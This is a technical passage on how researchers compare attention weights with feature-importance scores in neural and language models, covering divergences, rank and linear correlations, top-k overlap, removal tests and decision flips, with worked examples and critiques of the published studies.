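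Stefani and colleagues found a sharper conflict on chest X-rays when they compared a radiologist's gaze with importance maps from several image models. They scored similarity as one minus the base-2 Jensen-Shannon divergence.

| Model and method | Jensen-Shannon similarity | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Mamba, MambaLRP | 0.821 | −0.011 |
| ResNet50, ScoreCAM | 0.737 | 0.352 |
| Vision transformer, ViTLRP | 0.482 | 0.162 |

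Vision Mamba, a model without ordinary attention, ranks first by divergence and last by correlation. Stefani and colleagues conclude that its map shows where to look but not how strongly. This is doubtful, because if both maps were high inside a shared region and low outside it, the correlation over all pixels would be clearly positive, even if the values inside the region were unrelated. Two widely spread, unrelated maps would produce high similarity with no correlation. Measuring the similarity between the gaze map and a uniform map would help settle the question.

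A study that uses only one measure cannot reveal such conflicts. Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, used only KL to compare attention with the gaze of 23 people reading film plots. Recurrent and convolutional networks answered more questions correctly on texts where their attention was closer to human gaze (rank correlations of −0.73 and −0.72 between divergence and the number of correct models). XLNet, a transformer, showed no significant correlation (−0.16). Sood and colleagues conclude that resembling human attention does not guarantee the best performance.

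The conclusion is reasonable, since XLNet was the most accurate, but the missing correlation is weak support for it because XLNet answered almost every question correctly, which left little variation to explain. The attention scores were also computed differently. For XLNet, the researchers took the largest weight in each token's row of the last layer and then normalised, while the other networks supplied word-level weights directly. They found the recurrent networks significantly closer to human gaze than XLNet, by 0.003 in KL divergence. KL alone can't show whether that gap came from attending to different words or from spreading attention more evenly over the same ones.

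The choice of measure does not always change which model ranks first. In *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (2026), the same model came closest to programmers' gaze on all three datasets by all four measures. On one dataset, its linear correlation was 0.45, against 0.27 and 0.21 for the alternatives. But the measures were three correlations and cosine similarity, none of which changes when all the scores in a list are multiplied by a positive constant. A divergence would have been a more independent check.

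## Rank correlation, linear correlation and overlap of the top items

Correlations can be calculated without turning removal effects into shares, because they work with negative numbers and don't depend on the units of either list. They can also be higher for a list that looks worse by a divergence. In the earlier three-item example, the reversed attention scores had the smaller divergence, but their linear correlation with the importance shares is −0.93, compared with 0.79 for the correctly ordered scores.

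### Kendall's tau, Spearman's rho and Pearson's r

Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of items. A pair is concordant if the same item comes first in both lists, and discordant if a different item does. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n items,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ is 1 for lists in the same order and −1 for lists in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the two lists agree on the order of a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs of items. A τ of 0.34 means agreement on 67% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

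Spearman's rho also uses only the order of the items. It replaces each score with its rank and takes the linear correlation of the ranks. If dᵢ is the difference between item i's two ranks, this comes to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Because the differences are squared, one item that is first in one list and last in the other lowers rho a great deal.

Pearson's r is the linear correlation of the scores themselves:

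r = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two lists. It reaches 1 only if the scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other. Any conversion that keeps the order, such as a softmax at any temperature, leaves tau and rho unchanged but can change r. This matters for attention because a head's weights grow exponentially with its match scores, so even a perfect relationship with removal effects could be curved.

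Ties need a rule, and they are common after researchers clip negative effects to zero. Suppose attention ranks four items in the order A, B, C, D, while the importance scores are 0.9 for A and zero for the rest. Three of the six pairs are tied in importance, and the other three are concordant, so the formula above gives a tau of 0.50. A variant, tau-b, reduces the denominator to allow for ties:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((n₀ − t₁)(n₀ − t₂))

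Here n₀ is the number of pairs, and t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each list. This formula gives 0.71. For rho, the tied items share their average rank of 3, and the correlation of the ranks is 0.77. The formula with dᵢ would give 0.80, but it is valid only without ties, as *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) notes. Pearson's r needs no special rule because it doesn't use ranks.

### Correlations in the five-item example

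The table applies the three coefficients to the attention scores and leave-one-out scores of the five-item example.

| Items and effects | Tau | Rho | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five, signed effects | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| All five, absolute effects | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| Without the sink, signed effects | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Without the sink, absolute effects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Six of the ten pairs are concordant and four are discordant. The sink is in three of the discordant pairs because it has the most attention but a smaller effect than items 2, 3 and 4. Dropping it leaves one discordant pair, items 2 and 5. Taking absolute values makes that pair concordant, since removing item 5 changes the answer's log-probability by 0.30 and removing item 2 changes it by 0.10. The resulting tau of 1 means that attention ranks the four remaining items by the size of their effects, not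 by how much they help.

Removing the sink changes Pearson's r the most, from −0.02 to 0.90, because the sink alone accounts for 74% of the squared deviations in the attention scores. The 0.90 depends heavily on item 3. Removing that item as well lowers r to 0.35 and tau to 0.33.

When an example has few items, rank correlations can take only a few values. Reversing a single pair changes Kendall's tau by 0.20 with five items and by 0.33 with four. A tau from one short example therefore means little, so researchers average over many examples.

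### Jain and Wallace's correlation experiment

Jain and Wallace mainly tested recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, produce one vector per word and combine the vectors with a single attention layer. Each word gets one attention weight, so there is no need to combine weights across heads or layers. For contrast, they also tested a simpler averaging encoder that doesn't mix information between words. The tasks included classifying reviews, news and hospital notes, answering questions about short texts and judging whether one sentence implies another.

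For each text in a test set, they followed four steps:

1. Run the model and record every word's attention weight.
2. Compute the size of the gradient for every word, with attention held fixed.
3. Remove each word in turn and record the total variation distance between the old and new predictions.
4. Compute tau between the attention weights and each of the two lists of importance scores.

They then averaged tau over the texts. The table shows seven of their datasets, with ranges where they reported each class separately.

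| Dataset | Average length | Leave-one-out, recurrent | Texts with a significant leave-one-out tau | Gradient, recurrent | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 19 | 0.33–0.34 | 47% | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 179 | 0.30–0.31 | 98–99% | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.05–0.14 | 28–51% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
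| Anemia (hospital notes) | 2,188 | 0.42–0.44 | 100% | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 761 | 0.16 | 95% | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| bAbI 2 (questions needing two facts) | 67 | 0.11 | 40% | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| SNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 14 | 0.43–0.44 | 59–61% | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |

With the recurrent network, agreement ranged from almost none to moderate. For one class of 20 Newsgroups, tau was 0.05, which means that attention and leave-one-out scores ordered 52.5% of word pairs the same way. The standard deviation for that class was 0.15, so many individual texts must have had a negative tau. For the hospital notes, the two sets of scores ordered a little over 70% of pairs the same way.

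Jain and Wallace point out that the share of significant results depends largely on text length. IMDB has a lower average tau than SST, but its texts are nine times as long, so almost every review has enough words to rule out a correlation of zero. A significant result shows that attention is related to the importance scores, but it doesn't show that attention is a good substitute for them.

Jain and Wallace concluded that attention weights do not agree strongly or consistently with standard importance scores. They supported the claim in their title with a second experiment, in which they altered the weights. They also acknowledged that it is subjective how strong a correlation should be before attention counts as an explanation.

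### Whether irrelevant words explain the low correlations

Tau counts every pair of words equally, including pairs in which neither word matters. Suppose ten words in a 179-word review are important, and attention ranks those ten first in the right order but ranks the other 169 at random. Pairs among the 169 make up 89% of all pairs, so tau would average about 0.11. The measured value of 0.30 on IMDB is higher, so either more words mattered or attention also ordered some of the minor ones correctly.

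Jain and Wallace admit that irrelevant words may add noise and lower tau, but they give two reasons to doubt that noise alone explains the low correlations. First, noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Yet that correlation was on average more than 0.2 higher than the correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores (except on SNLI), and about 0.25 higher than the correlation between attention and gradients. Second, attention agreed much better with leave-one-out scores in the averaging encoder, which is hard to explain by noise alone.

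Neither reply is conclusive. Gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure how the output responds to a word, so they may agree even on words with tiny effects. Training puts little pressure on attention to rank those words correctly, so they could lower attention's correlations with both measures while the correlation between the two measures stays high. In the averaging encoder, a word with a tiny attention weight can hardly affect the output, so the bottoms of the attention and importance rankings match largely because of the architecture. In a recurrent network, such a word can still affect the output through its neighbours' vectors.

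The replies make it unlikely that the low correlations are just random error in the importance scores. They don't show whether attention identifies the few most important words. Jain and Wallace accept that it might, but they note that it is hard to choose how many words to compare and to correlate two sets that contain different words.

### The argument for Pearson's r

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue that rank correlation is unsuitable for this kind of comparison. In their invented example, two methods score the words of a positive film review.

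| Word | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| old | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Japanese | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| movie | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Rashomon | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| is | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| great | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Both methods attribute the prediction to "great", and Pearson's r is 0.99, but tau is −0.43 because they rank the other six words in opposite orders. Jukić and colleagues argue that the exact order matters less than whether both methods give similar relative importance to the same words. They add that ranks are also unstable near the top when the leading scores are close.

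Neely and colleagues found a real example of this in a film-review sentence. Most of their heat maps for DistilBERT highlighted "technically" and looked much alike, but the average tau between methods was 0.01.

The example also shows the weakness of r. Without "great", both r and tau are −1. The 0.99 therefore comes entirely from one word, and it would be just as high if that word were an attention sink that both methods scored highly. Here r is a sensible measure for a user who only wants to know which word drove the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the methods agree on the second most important word.

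Jukić and colleagues then compared four importance methods with one another on a recurrent network and DistilBERT. The average r was higher than the average tau on every dataset, which they took as a sign that tau penalises minor differences too harshly. But a higher value doesn't make r the better measure, and the two coefficients have different scales. For scores that follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve for two variables), r = sin(πτ/2), so a tau of 0.50 corresponds to an r of 0.71 even with no unusual items. The last column of the table shows the average of the r values that this formula gives for each pair of methods.

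| Model and dataset | Average tau | Average r | r expected from scale alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, SST | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Recurrent network, IMDB | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| DistilBERT, SST | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Importance scores don't follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide. It suggests that the difference in scale explains nearly all of the gap for the recurrent network on SST, but only about half of it on IMDB. The remaining gap is larger on IMDB for both models. That fits the argument about minor words, since IMDB's longer reviews contain more of them, but a few very large scores could also cause the difference.

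The choice of coefficient can change whether agreement appears to rise or fall. Jukić and colleagues also trained the recurrent network with the penalty that Mohankumar and colleagues had used to make word vectors more varied. With the penalty, average agreement between importance methods on SUBJ, a set of subjective and objective film snippets, fell from 0.52 to 0.48 by tau but rose from 0.66 to 0.70 by r. On IMDB, it rose from 0.47 to 0.52 by tau but fell from 0.72 to 0.64 by r.

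Changing the coefficient is unlikely to turn weak agreement between attention and importance scores into strong agreement. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) found an average tau of 0.17 between attention and importance methods such as integrated gradients, across a recurrent network and DistilBERT. In a 2022 study of the same models and datasets, Neely and colleagues also calculated rho and r and reported similar results. Reporting both tau and r still lets readers see when a few large scores are responsible for the agreement.

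### Weighting pairs near the top

A weighted tau keeps the comparison of pairs but makes some pairs count more:

τ_w = Σ wᵢⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ

The sums run over all pairs, and sᵢⱼ is 1 for a concordant pair and −1 for a discordant one. The weight wᵢⱼ might be the sum of the two items' scores. In the film-review example, weighting by method A's scores raises tau from −0.43 to 0.71, because every pair that includes "great" counts far more than the others.

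Researchers have to decide which list supplies the weights. In the five-item example, the ordinary tau is 0.20. Weighting pairs by attention scores lowers it to −0.12, because the sink's discordant pairs count most. Weighting them by the absolute removal effects raises it to 0.47. Attention weighting tests whether highly attended items are important, while removal-effect weighting tests whether attention ranks the important items correctly.

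Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, used a correlation weighted by attention to compare attention weights with mutual information, which measures how much a word's internal vector reveals about the model's output. They found consistently positive correlations with a recurrent encoder and Bahdanau attention. When attention weights were nearly equal, their order didn't match the order of the mutual information.

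They calculated mutual information across a whole dataset, first for the most attended word in every text, then for the second most attended, and so on. Their correlations therefore show that highly attended positions tend to be more informative over many texts, but the ranking of words in a single heat map could still be poor.

### Overlap of the top items

The simplest way to leave out unimportant items is to compare only the highest-scoring ones. Top-k overlap is the fraction of items that two top-k lists share:

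overlap = |top k by attention ∩ top k by importance| / k

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, proposed measuring the overlap of top features after interviewing 25 data scientists who use importance methods at work. Twenty-one described the set of top features as the most critical information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. All but one of the 25 said that the raw values from different methods are not directly comparable. This counts against r, but not decisively, because r can be high even when the values differ, as long as they are linearly related.

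The data scientists also cared about order and sign, which overlap does not measure. Krishna and colleagues therefore proposed stricter versions that count a shared item only if it has the same rank, the same sign or both. Sign agreement makes little sense for attention, since the weights are never negative.

The table shows the overlap in the five-item example, using signed effects, along with the lowest value that any two rankings could have.

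| k | All five items | Lowest possible | Without the sink | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With all five items, overlap rises steadily with k, but the 0.75 at k = 4 is not evidence of agreement, because two lists of four items drawn from five must share at least three. The 0.67 without the sink is also the lowest possible overlap for k = 3. The number of items affects overlap in longer texts too, because two random rankings of n items share on average k/n of their top k. With k = 5, the expected overlap is 25% for a text of 20 tokens and 2.5% for one of 200.

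Ties can also change the overlap. In the earlier example with A at 0.9 and three items at zero, the top two by attention are A and B. The overlap for k = 2 is 1 if B is also ranked second by importance, and 0.5 if C or D is. Near-ties cause a similar problem, since a tiny difference in score can decide whether an item is in the top k.

There is no standard value of k. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, cite studies that set k to 1 or 2, to 6, and to a quarter of the average sentence length, which came to 11. They compared six importance methods on DistilBERT, using pairs of sentences in which people had marked an average of four important words. Agreement on individual tokens generally rose as k approached the length of the text.

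Their measure, agreement@k, is an average over all tokens that appear in at least one top-k list. Each token's score is the fraction of methods that selected it. For two methods, the average equals k divided by the number of different tokens selected, so it ranges from 0.5 when the lists share no tokens to 1 when they are identical. Two lists of four tokens that share two have an ordinary overlap of 0.50 but an agreement@k of 0.67.

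### Letting k vary with the text

Kamp and colleagues proposed choosing k separately for each method and text. They select a token if its score is higher than both neighbours' scores and above the average for the text, and k is the number of such peaks. A short text with one clear peak then contributes one token, and a cluster of neighbouring high scores counts once. The average k was 4.5 for one method based on Shapley values and 7.3 for integrated gradients.

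Compared with fixed values of k, the dynamic choice mainly helped integrated gradients and a related method that multiplies each gradient by its input. For the second method, agreement improved by 0.10 over k = 1, by 0.02 over k = 4 and by 0.01 over k = 5, but did not improve over larger fixed values. Part of the gain over small values may come from selecting more tokens, because agreement tends to rise with k. The results better support the more modest claim that the dynamic choice does about as well as a fixed k based on human annotations, without needing the annotations.

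Applying this rule to attention would require dealing with sinks first. In the five-item example, item 3's attention score only equals the average of 0.20, so item 3 doesn't count as a peak, although it is by far the most important item. Without the sink, the average falls to 0.10, and item 3 is the only peak in both lists. The rule also assumes that neighbouring items belong together, which is reasonable for words in a sentence but not for passages that a search engine returned in arbitrary order.

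Overlap can also look low when two methods select different words from the same phrase. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) give an example in which no two methods selected the same top four tokens, and together the methods selected 12 of the 13 tokens. But most methods chose at least one word from "are standing" and one from "are unloading". Comparing phrases instead of tokens reduced many such differences.

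Phrases may be the better unit if a user only needs to find the relevant part of a sentence, but they also raise the overlap expected by chance. The texts had an average of 24.4 tokens but only 15.3 phrases, so two random selections of four would overlap by about 16% for tokens and 26% for phrases. Scoring sentences or passages has the same effect, which is one reason not to compare overlaps from those studies directly with overlaps from single tokens.

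### Correlations in language models since 2025

Recent studies of large language models mostly use Spearman's rho, but they differ in what they correlate. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) used prompts containing examples with numerical ratings, and correlated each example's rating with the average attention from the generated text to that example. Averaged over layers and heads, the correlation was 0.31 for Llama3-8B and 0.43 for Llama3-70B. In the best single layer, it was 0.54 for the 8B model and 0.71 for the 70B model.

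These values are higher than many from the older studies, but the ratings do not measure the effect of removing an example. The values show that the models attend more to highly rated examples, not that those examples had more influence on the output. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also raises the best-layer figures.

Kolawole and Smith (2026), in *EpiKV*, compared attention scores with the effects of removing tokens in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes long solutions before answering. They took correctly solved mathematics problems and overwrote one window of 32 tokens at a time with filler. If the model's answer changed, they labelled the window important. A token's attention score was the total attention it received, as in H2O.

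| Problems | Rho, total attention and importance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.050 | 0.113 |
| AIME-2024 | −0.011 | 0.354 |

Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The MATH-500 result is fairly good evidence against a strong relationship, but the AIME result rests on the equivalent of only eight independent solutions and is compatible with any correlation from about −0.7 to 0.7. Kolawole and Smith report that changes in the model's internal vectors track importance more closely, with correlations of 0.141 and −0.109 for the two layers they use on MATH-500. These are further from zero than 0.050, but the differences are smaller than the standard error.

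The labels also limit how high rho can go. In one MATH-500 sample, 17.6% of windows were labeled important. At that rate, even a score that ranked every important window first would have a rho of only about 0.66 with the yes-or-no labels. Some of the labels were also wrong about the content because the filler was an end-of-text token. With three other fillers, the share of important windows fell to between 11% and 12%.

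Kolawole and Smith also warn against pooling tokens from a whole solution, because a signal that drifts with position can correlate with importance without ranking nearby tokens well. Pooling different texts creates a similar problem for attention. Longer texts have smaller average weights because more words share the same total, and removing a single word from them often matters less. Pooled scores could therefore correlate even if attention ranked the words at random within every text. Jain and Wallace avoided this by calculating tau for each text and then averaging the values.

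The choice of items can also raise a correlation. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied small changes to a model's internal vectors that imitate adding or removing a suggestion in the prompt. They used integrated gradients to score the change at each token, then undid selected changes one at a time and measured the effect. The median rho between scores and measured effects within a text was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

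Each of these correlations covers only ten tokens, five with the highest scores and five chosen at random. Mixing clearly important tokens with mostly unimportant ones should give a higher rho than using ten tokens with similar scores. Yu and Ha compared only the five items with the most attention, which is nearly the opposite approach. As a baseline, Im and colleagues ranked the same ten tokens by the size of the change alone, which gave 0.36 and 0.53. Integrated gradients therefore added something, but size accounted for much of the agreement.

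Some studies use attention as the reference rather than as the score being tested. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) uses rho to compare scores for stored tokens with the attention those tokens receive later. It describes later attention as a stand-in for use, not as true importance. A high rho in that study means that a score predicts later attention, which helps with cache eviction only if attention is a good guide to what the model needs.

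The linear datamodeling score correlates predicted and actual results across random ablations, rather than scores across items. A few influential items can produce most of the differences between ablations, so the score can be high even if the minor items are in the wrong order. ContextCite's high values on this score therefore can't be compared with a rho or tau calculated across the items of one text.

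Attention rankings can also be unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten variants of DistilBERT by adding small random changes to its attention, to imitate separate training runs. It ranked the tokens of ten sentences by the average attention they received, and the mean rho between rankings from different variants was only 0.637. A correlation between attention and importance scores in one trained model may therefore not hold in another copy of that model, even if both make similar predictions.

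## Testing attention by removing groups of items

Correlations and overlaps require a complete list of importance scores, and any fault in that list makes attention look worse. Researchers can do without the list by using attention weights to choose which items to remove, or to predict the effect of a removal, and then running the model to measure the result. Unlike leave-one-out scoring, these tests can also remove several items at once.

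### Top-k drop

The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the model's response R after removing the k items with the highest scores:

drop = log p(R | all items) − log p(R | all items except the top k)

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to compare methods of scoring the sentences in a document. A larger drop means the method found sentences the model relied on more. For k = 1, removing the item with the highest leave-one-out score gives the largest possible drop. For larger k, finding the best set would mean trying every set of that size.

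The table shows the drops in the five-item example, assuming that the effects of separate removals add up.

| k | Top k by attention | Best possible | Average random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.50 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.90 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 1.03 |

For k = 1, removing the item with the most attention does worse than removing one at random, because that item is the sink. For k = 2, removing the two items with the most attention produces 80% of the largest drop possible for any pair, although only one of them is in the pair that produces the largest drop. Top-k overlap counts every missed item equally, while the top-k drop depends on how much the missed item mattered.

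The amount of text removed with k sentences depends on their length. Summed attention scores favour long sentences, so part of the drop when the top-scoring sentences are removed may come from removing more words. Random sets of the same total length would be a fairer baseline than random sets of k sentences.

### The linear datamodeling score

The top-k drop tests only the top of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score tests whether the scores predict the effects of removing arbitrary sets of items. It comes from research that traces a model's predictions to its training examples. For the items in an input, the calculation has four steps:

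1. Choose many random sets of items to remove.
2. For each set, add up the scores of the items that remain. This sum is the predicted result.
3. Run the model on the remaining items and record the probability of its original response.
4. Calculate Spearman's rho between the predicted and actual results.

A score of zero is not the right baseline here, because the random sets differ in size. Removing more items usually does more harm, so even a list that gives every item the same score will predict some of the results. If effects add up and each item has an even chance of removal, the linear correlation between predicted and actual results equals the cosine similarity of the two lists:

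Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ / √(Σᵢ aᵢ² · Σᵢ uᵢ²)

where aᵢ is the attention score and uᵢ the removal effect. In the five-item example, this gives 0.33 for attention and 0.49 for equal scores. Without the sink, attention gets 0.86 and equal scores get 0.54. The baseline is lower when few items matter. If 2 of 98 sentences matter equally and the rest not at all, equal scores get only 0.14.

That case resembles an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, in which Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

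The researchers then tested several scoring methods with both measures, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. For the attention scores, they took a plain average over all heads and layers and summed it within each sentence. With Llama-3-8B, attention did nearly as well as ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random removals for each example. With Phi-3-mini, it did badly on the same datasets. This contrast led to the work on AT2. In 2026, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* listed both measures as existing ways to evaluate such scores.

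### Decision flips and keeping only the top items

When a model chooses among a few classes, researchers can remove items in order of their scores until the predicted class changes. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. Ideally, researchers would compare each ranking with the smallest set of items whose removal changes the class, but finding that set usually takes too many model runs, so they compare rankings with each other.

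The opposite test keeps the top items and removes everything else:

loss = f(x) − f(only the top items)

where f is the probability of the class predicted from the full input x. A small loss means that the top items are enough to support the prediction. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, averaged this loss over keeping 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. The loss can be negative, because discarding items that count against the prediction makes the model more confident.

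Hase and colleagues also found that a ranking may miss the best set of tokens even when it comes from removal experiments. LIME ranks tokens by fitting a linear model to the results of random removals. In 9 of 10 comparisons, its top tokens gave a larger loss than the best set found by a random search with the same budget, typically about 1,000 runs of the model.

A user who cares about correct answers can use the same test to measure utility. When Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues kept only the sentences that ContextCite scored highest, Llama-3-8B answered questions more accurately than it did with the full text. The discarded sentences may still have influenced the original answers by making them less accurate.

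### How a redundant pair reverses the result

Suppose passages A and B both contain the answer to a question, and passage C adds a little helpful background. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 with all three passages. Removing just one of A and B doesn't change this probability. Removing C lowers it to 0.80, whether the model still has both A and B or only one of them. With only C, the probability is 0.10, and with no passages it is 0.05.

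The leave-one-out scores, measured as falls in probability, are therefore 0, 0 and 0.10. Suppose the attention scores are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15.

| Test | Attention | Leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with leave-one-out scores | −0.87 | 1.00 |
| Fall after removing the top item | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Fall after removing the top two | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Removals needed to go below 0.50 | 2 | 3 |
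| Loss when keeping only the top item | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Linear datamodeling score, all eight subsets | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Removing the two items with the highest attention weights eliminates the answer, and keeping only the top item nearly preserves it. Attention looks almost completely wrong when items are tested one at a time because the leave-one-out scores rank C first and do not identify the pair that the answer depends on.

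Group removal doesn't always favour attention. If the model had attended mainly to A and C, removing those two would have left B in place and produced a top-two drop of only 0.10. Reporting several values of k makes such failures easier to see, since the drop rises sharply once the last copy is removed.

### Serrano and Smith's tests

Serrano and Smith ran the best-known early version of these tests in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They trained 24 text classifiers to predict the topics of questions on Yahoo Answers or the star ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Half the models attended directly to words, while the rest combined words into sentence vectors and then attended to the sentences. Sixteen had a recurrent or convolutional encoder that mixed information between neighbouring words or sentences before the final attention layer, and eight had no encoder.

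The researchers removed items only at that final layer. They set the chosen attention weights to zero, renormalised the others and reran the classification layer. Without renormalisation, the combined vector would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never happened in training. The item vectors stayed the same, so this was an easier test for attention than deleting words from the text.

The first test compared the effect of removing the item with the most attention to that of removing another item chosen at random. Removing the most attended item usually changed the output more, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence. Most exceptions occurred when the two items' attention weights were almost equal. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the two removals often had nearly the same effect.

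Decisions rarely changed. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, removing the most attended sentence flipped between 9% and 14% of decisions, depending on the dataset, even though these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence was spread across sentences, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. A redundant pair has the same effect on a smaller scale.

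They then removed items cumulatively until the decision changed, using four orderings:

- attention weight, from highest to lowest;
- the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight;
- that gradient multiplied by the attention weight;
- random order.

Removing items in order of attention weight often flipped the model's decision with fewer removals than random order, but ordering by gradient usually took even fewer. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ordering took fewer removals than the attention ordering in more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient ordering took fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ordering did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ordering by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often took slightly fewer removals than ordering by the gradient alone.

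In 14 of the 24 models, removing only the item with the highest attention flipped more decisions than removing only the item with the highest gradient. The gradient's advantage when groups of items were removed therefore came largely from texts that needed several removals before the decision flipped.

The comparison favours gradients in one respect. Items with a high gradient support the predicted class, so removing them makes the model more likely to change its decision. Attention weights have no sign, so a heavily attended item may support another class, and removing it would then strengthen the original decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might do better under a definition of importance that counts influence on any class.

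They also found that many decisions flipped only late in the removal process, whichever ordering they used. Some models with recurrent encoders kept their decisions until nearly all items were removed, even though they attended to hundreds of words. Decisions flipped sooner with convolutional encoders, which mix only neighbouring words, and much sooner with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This pattern suggests that recurrent encoders copy the evidence into the vectors of many words, so removing a few vectors has little effect.

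### Flip tests on newer models

Serrano and Smith warned that flips would be too coarse a test for models that write text, because almost any change to the input might alter the next word. Flips still work when a language model answers from a short list of labels. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) used them on two sentiment datasets and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. They removed 5% of the tokens at a time in order of importance and recorded how many answers had flipped. They also ran the reverse test, restoring the most important tokens first.

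The table shows the area under each curve, averaged over the three datasets. Higher is better for removal, and lower is better for restoration.

| Ordering | Removal, Llama-3.1-8B | Removal, Mistral-7B | Restoration, Llama-3.1-8B | Restoration, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 0.276 | 0.302 | 0.152 | 0.143 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 |
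| Value zeroing | 0.286 | 0.283 | 0.150 | 0.162 |
| Random | 0.231 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 0.224 |

Attention clearly beat random order and did better than the gradient at removal. The gradient's lead in the 2019 tests therefore doesn't hold for every model and set-up, but the two studies used different gradients. Huang and Chan took the gradient with respect to the input tokens and used only its size, which doesn't show which tokens supported the answer. The result also depended on the task. On BoolQ, the gradient scored 0.296 and 0.306 at removal in the two models, while attention scored 0.239 and 0.278.

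### Attention and later questions about an image

A model that discusses an image over several turns can process the image once and keep it in the KV cache. Eviction methods often delete the parts that received little attention during the current question. If the first question is about a mug, the model may lose the clock beside it and be unable to answer a later question about the time.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, tested this practice on VisDial, a dataset of ten-turn conversations about photographs. They selected 200 conversations before seeing any results and divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid of regions. They rescaled each layer's attention weights on the image to sum to one, then scored each region by the average weight from the first question to the region's tokens, over all heads and layers.

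They then hid one region's cached entries at a time and measured the effect on the nine later answers:

Uᵣ = L(without region r) − L(full image)

where L is the average negative log-probability per token of the reference answers. Uᵣ is a utility, because it concerns reference answers, and it is positive if the region helps. Every version of a conversation contained the same earlier answers, so differences in the model's own replies could not affect the comparison.

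In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average rank correlation between attention and later utility was −0.103, with a 95% interval from −0.147 to −0.048. This correlation is weak and negative, so regions with more attention tended to be slightly less useful later. The correlation was −0.034 on an 8 by 8 grid, and the result for a 2 by 2 grid was inconclusive.

The researchers also kept groups of regions and hid the rest. They compared choosing the group by attention, at random, and by each region's measured utility. The table shows the difference between L under each method and L under random choice, where a positive number means worse answers.

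| Share of regions kept | Attention, 4 by 4 | Attention, 8 by 8 | Measured utility, 4 by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.053 | +0.092 | −0.197 |
| 50% | +0.062 | +0.055 | −0.166 |
| 75% | +0.027 | +0.016 | −0.110 |

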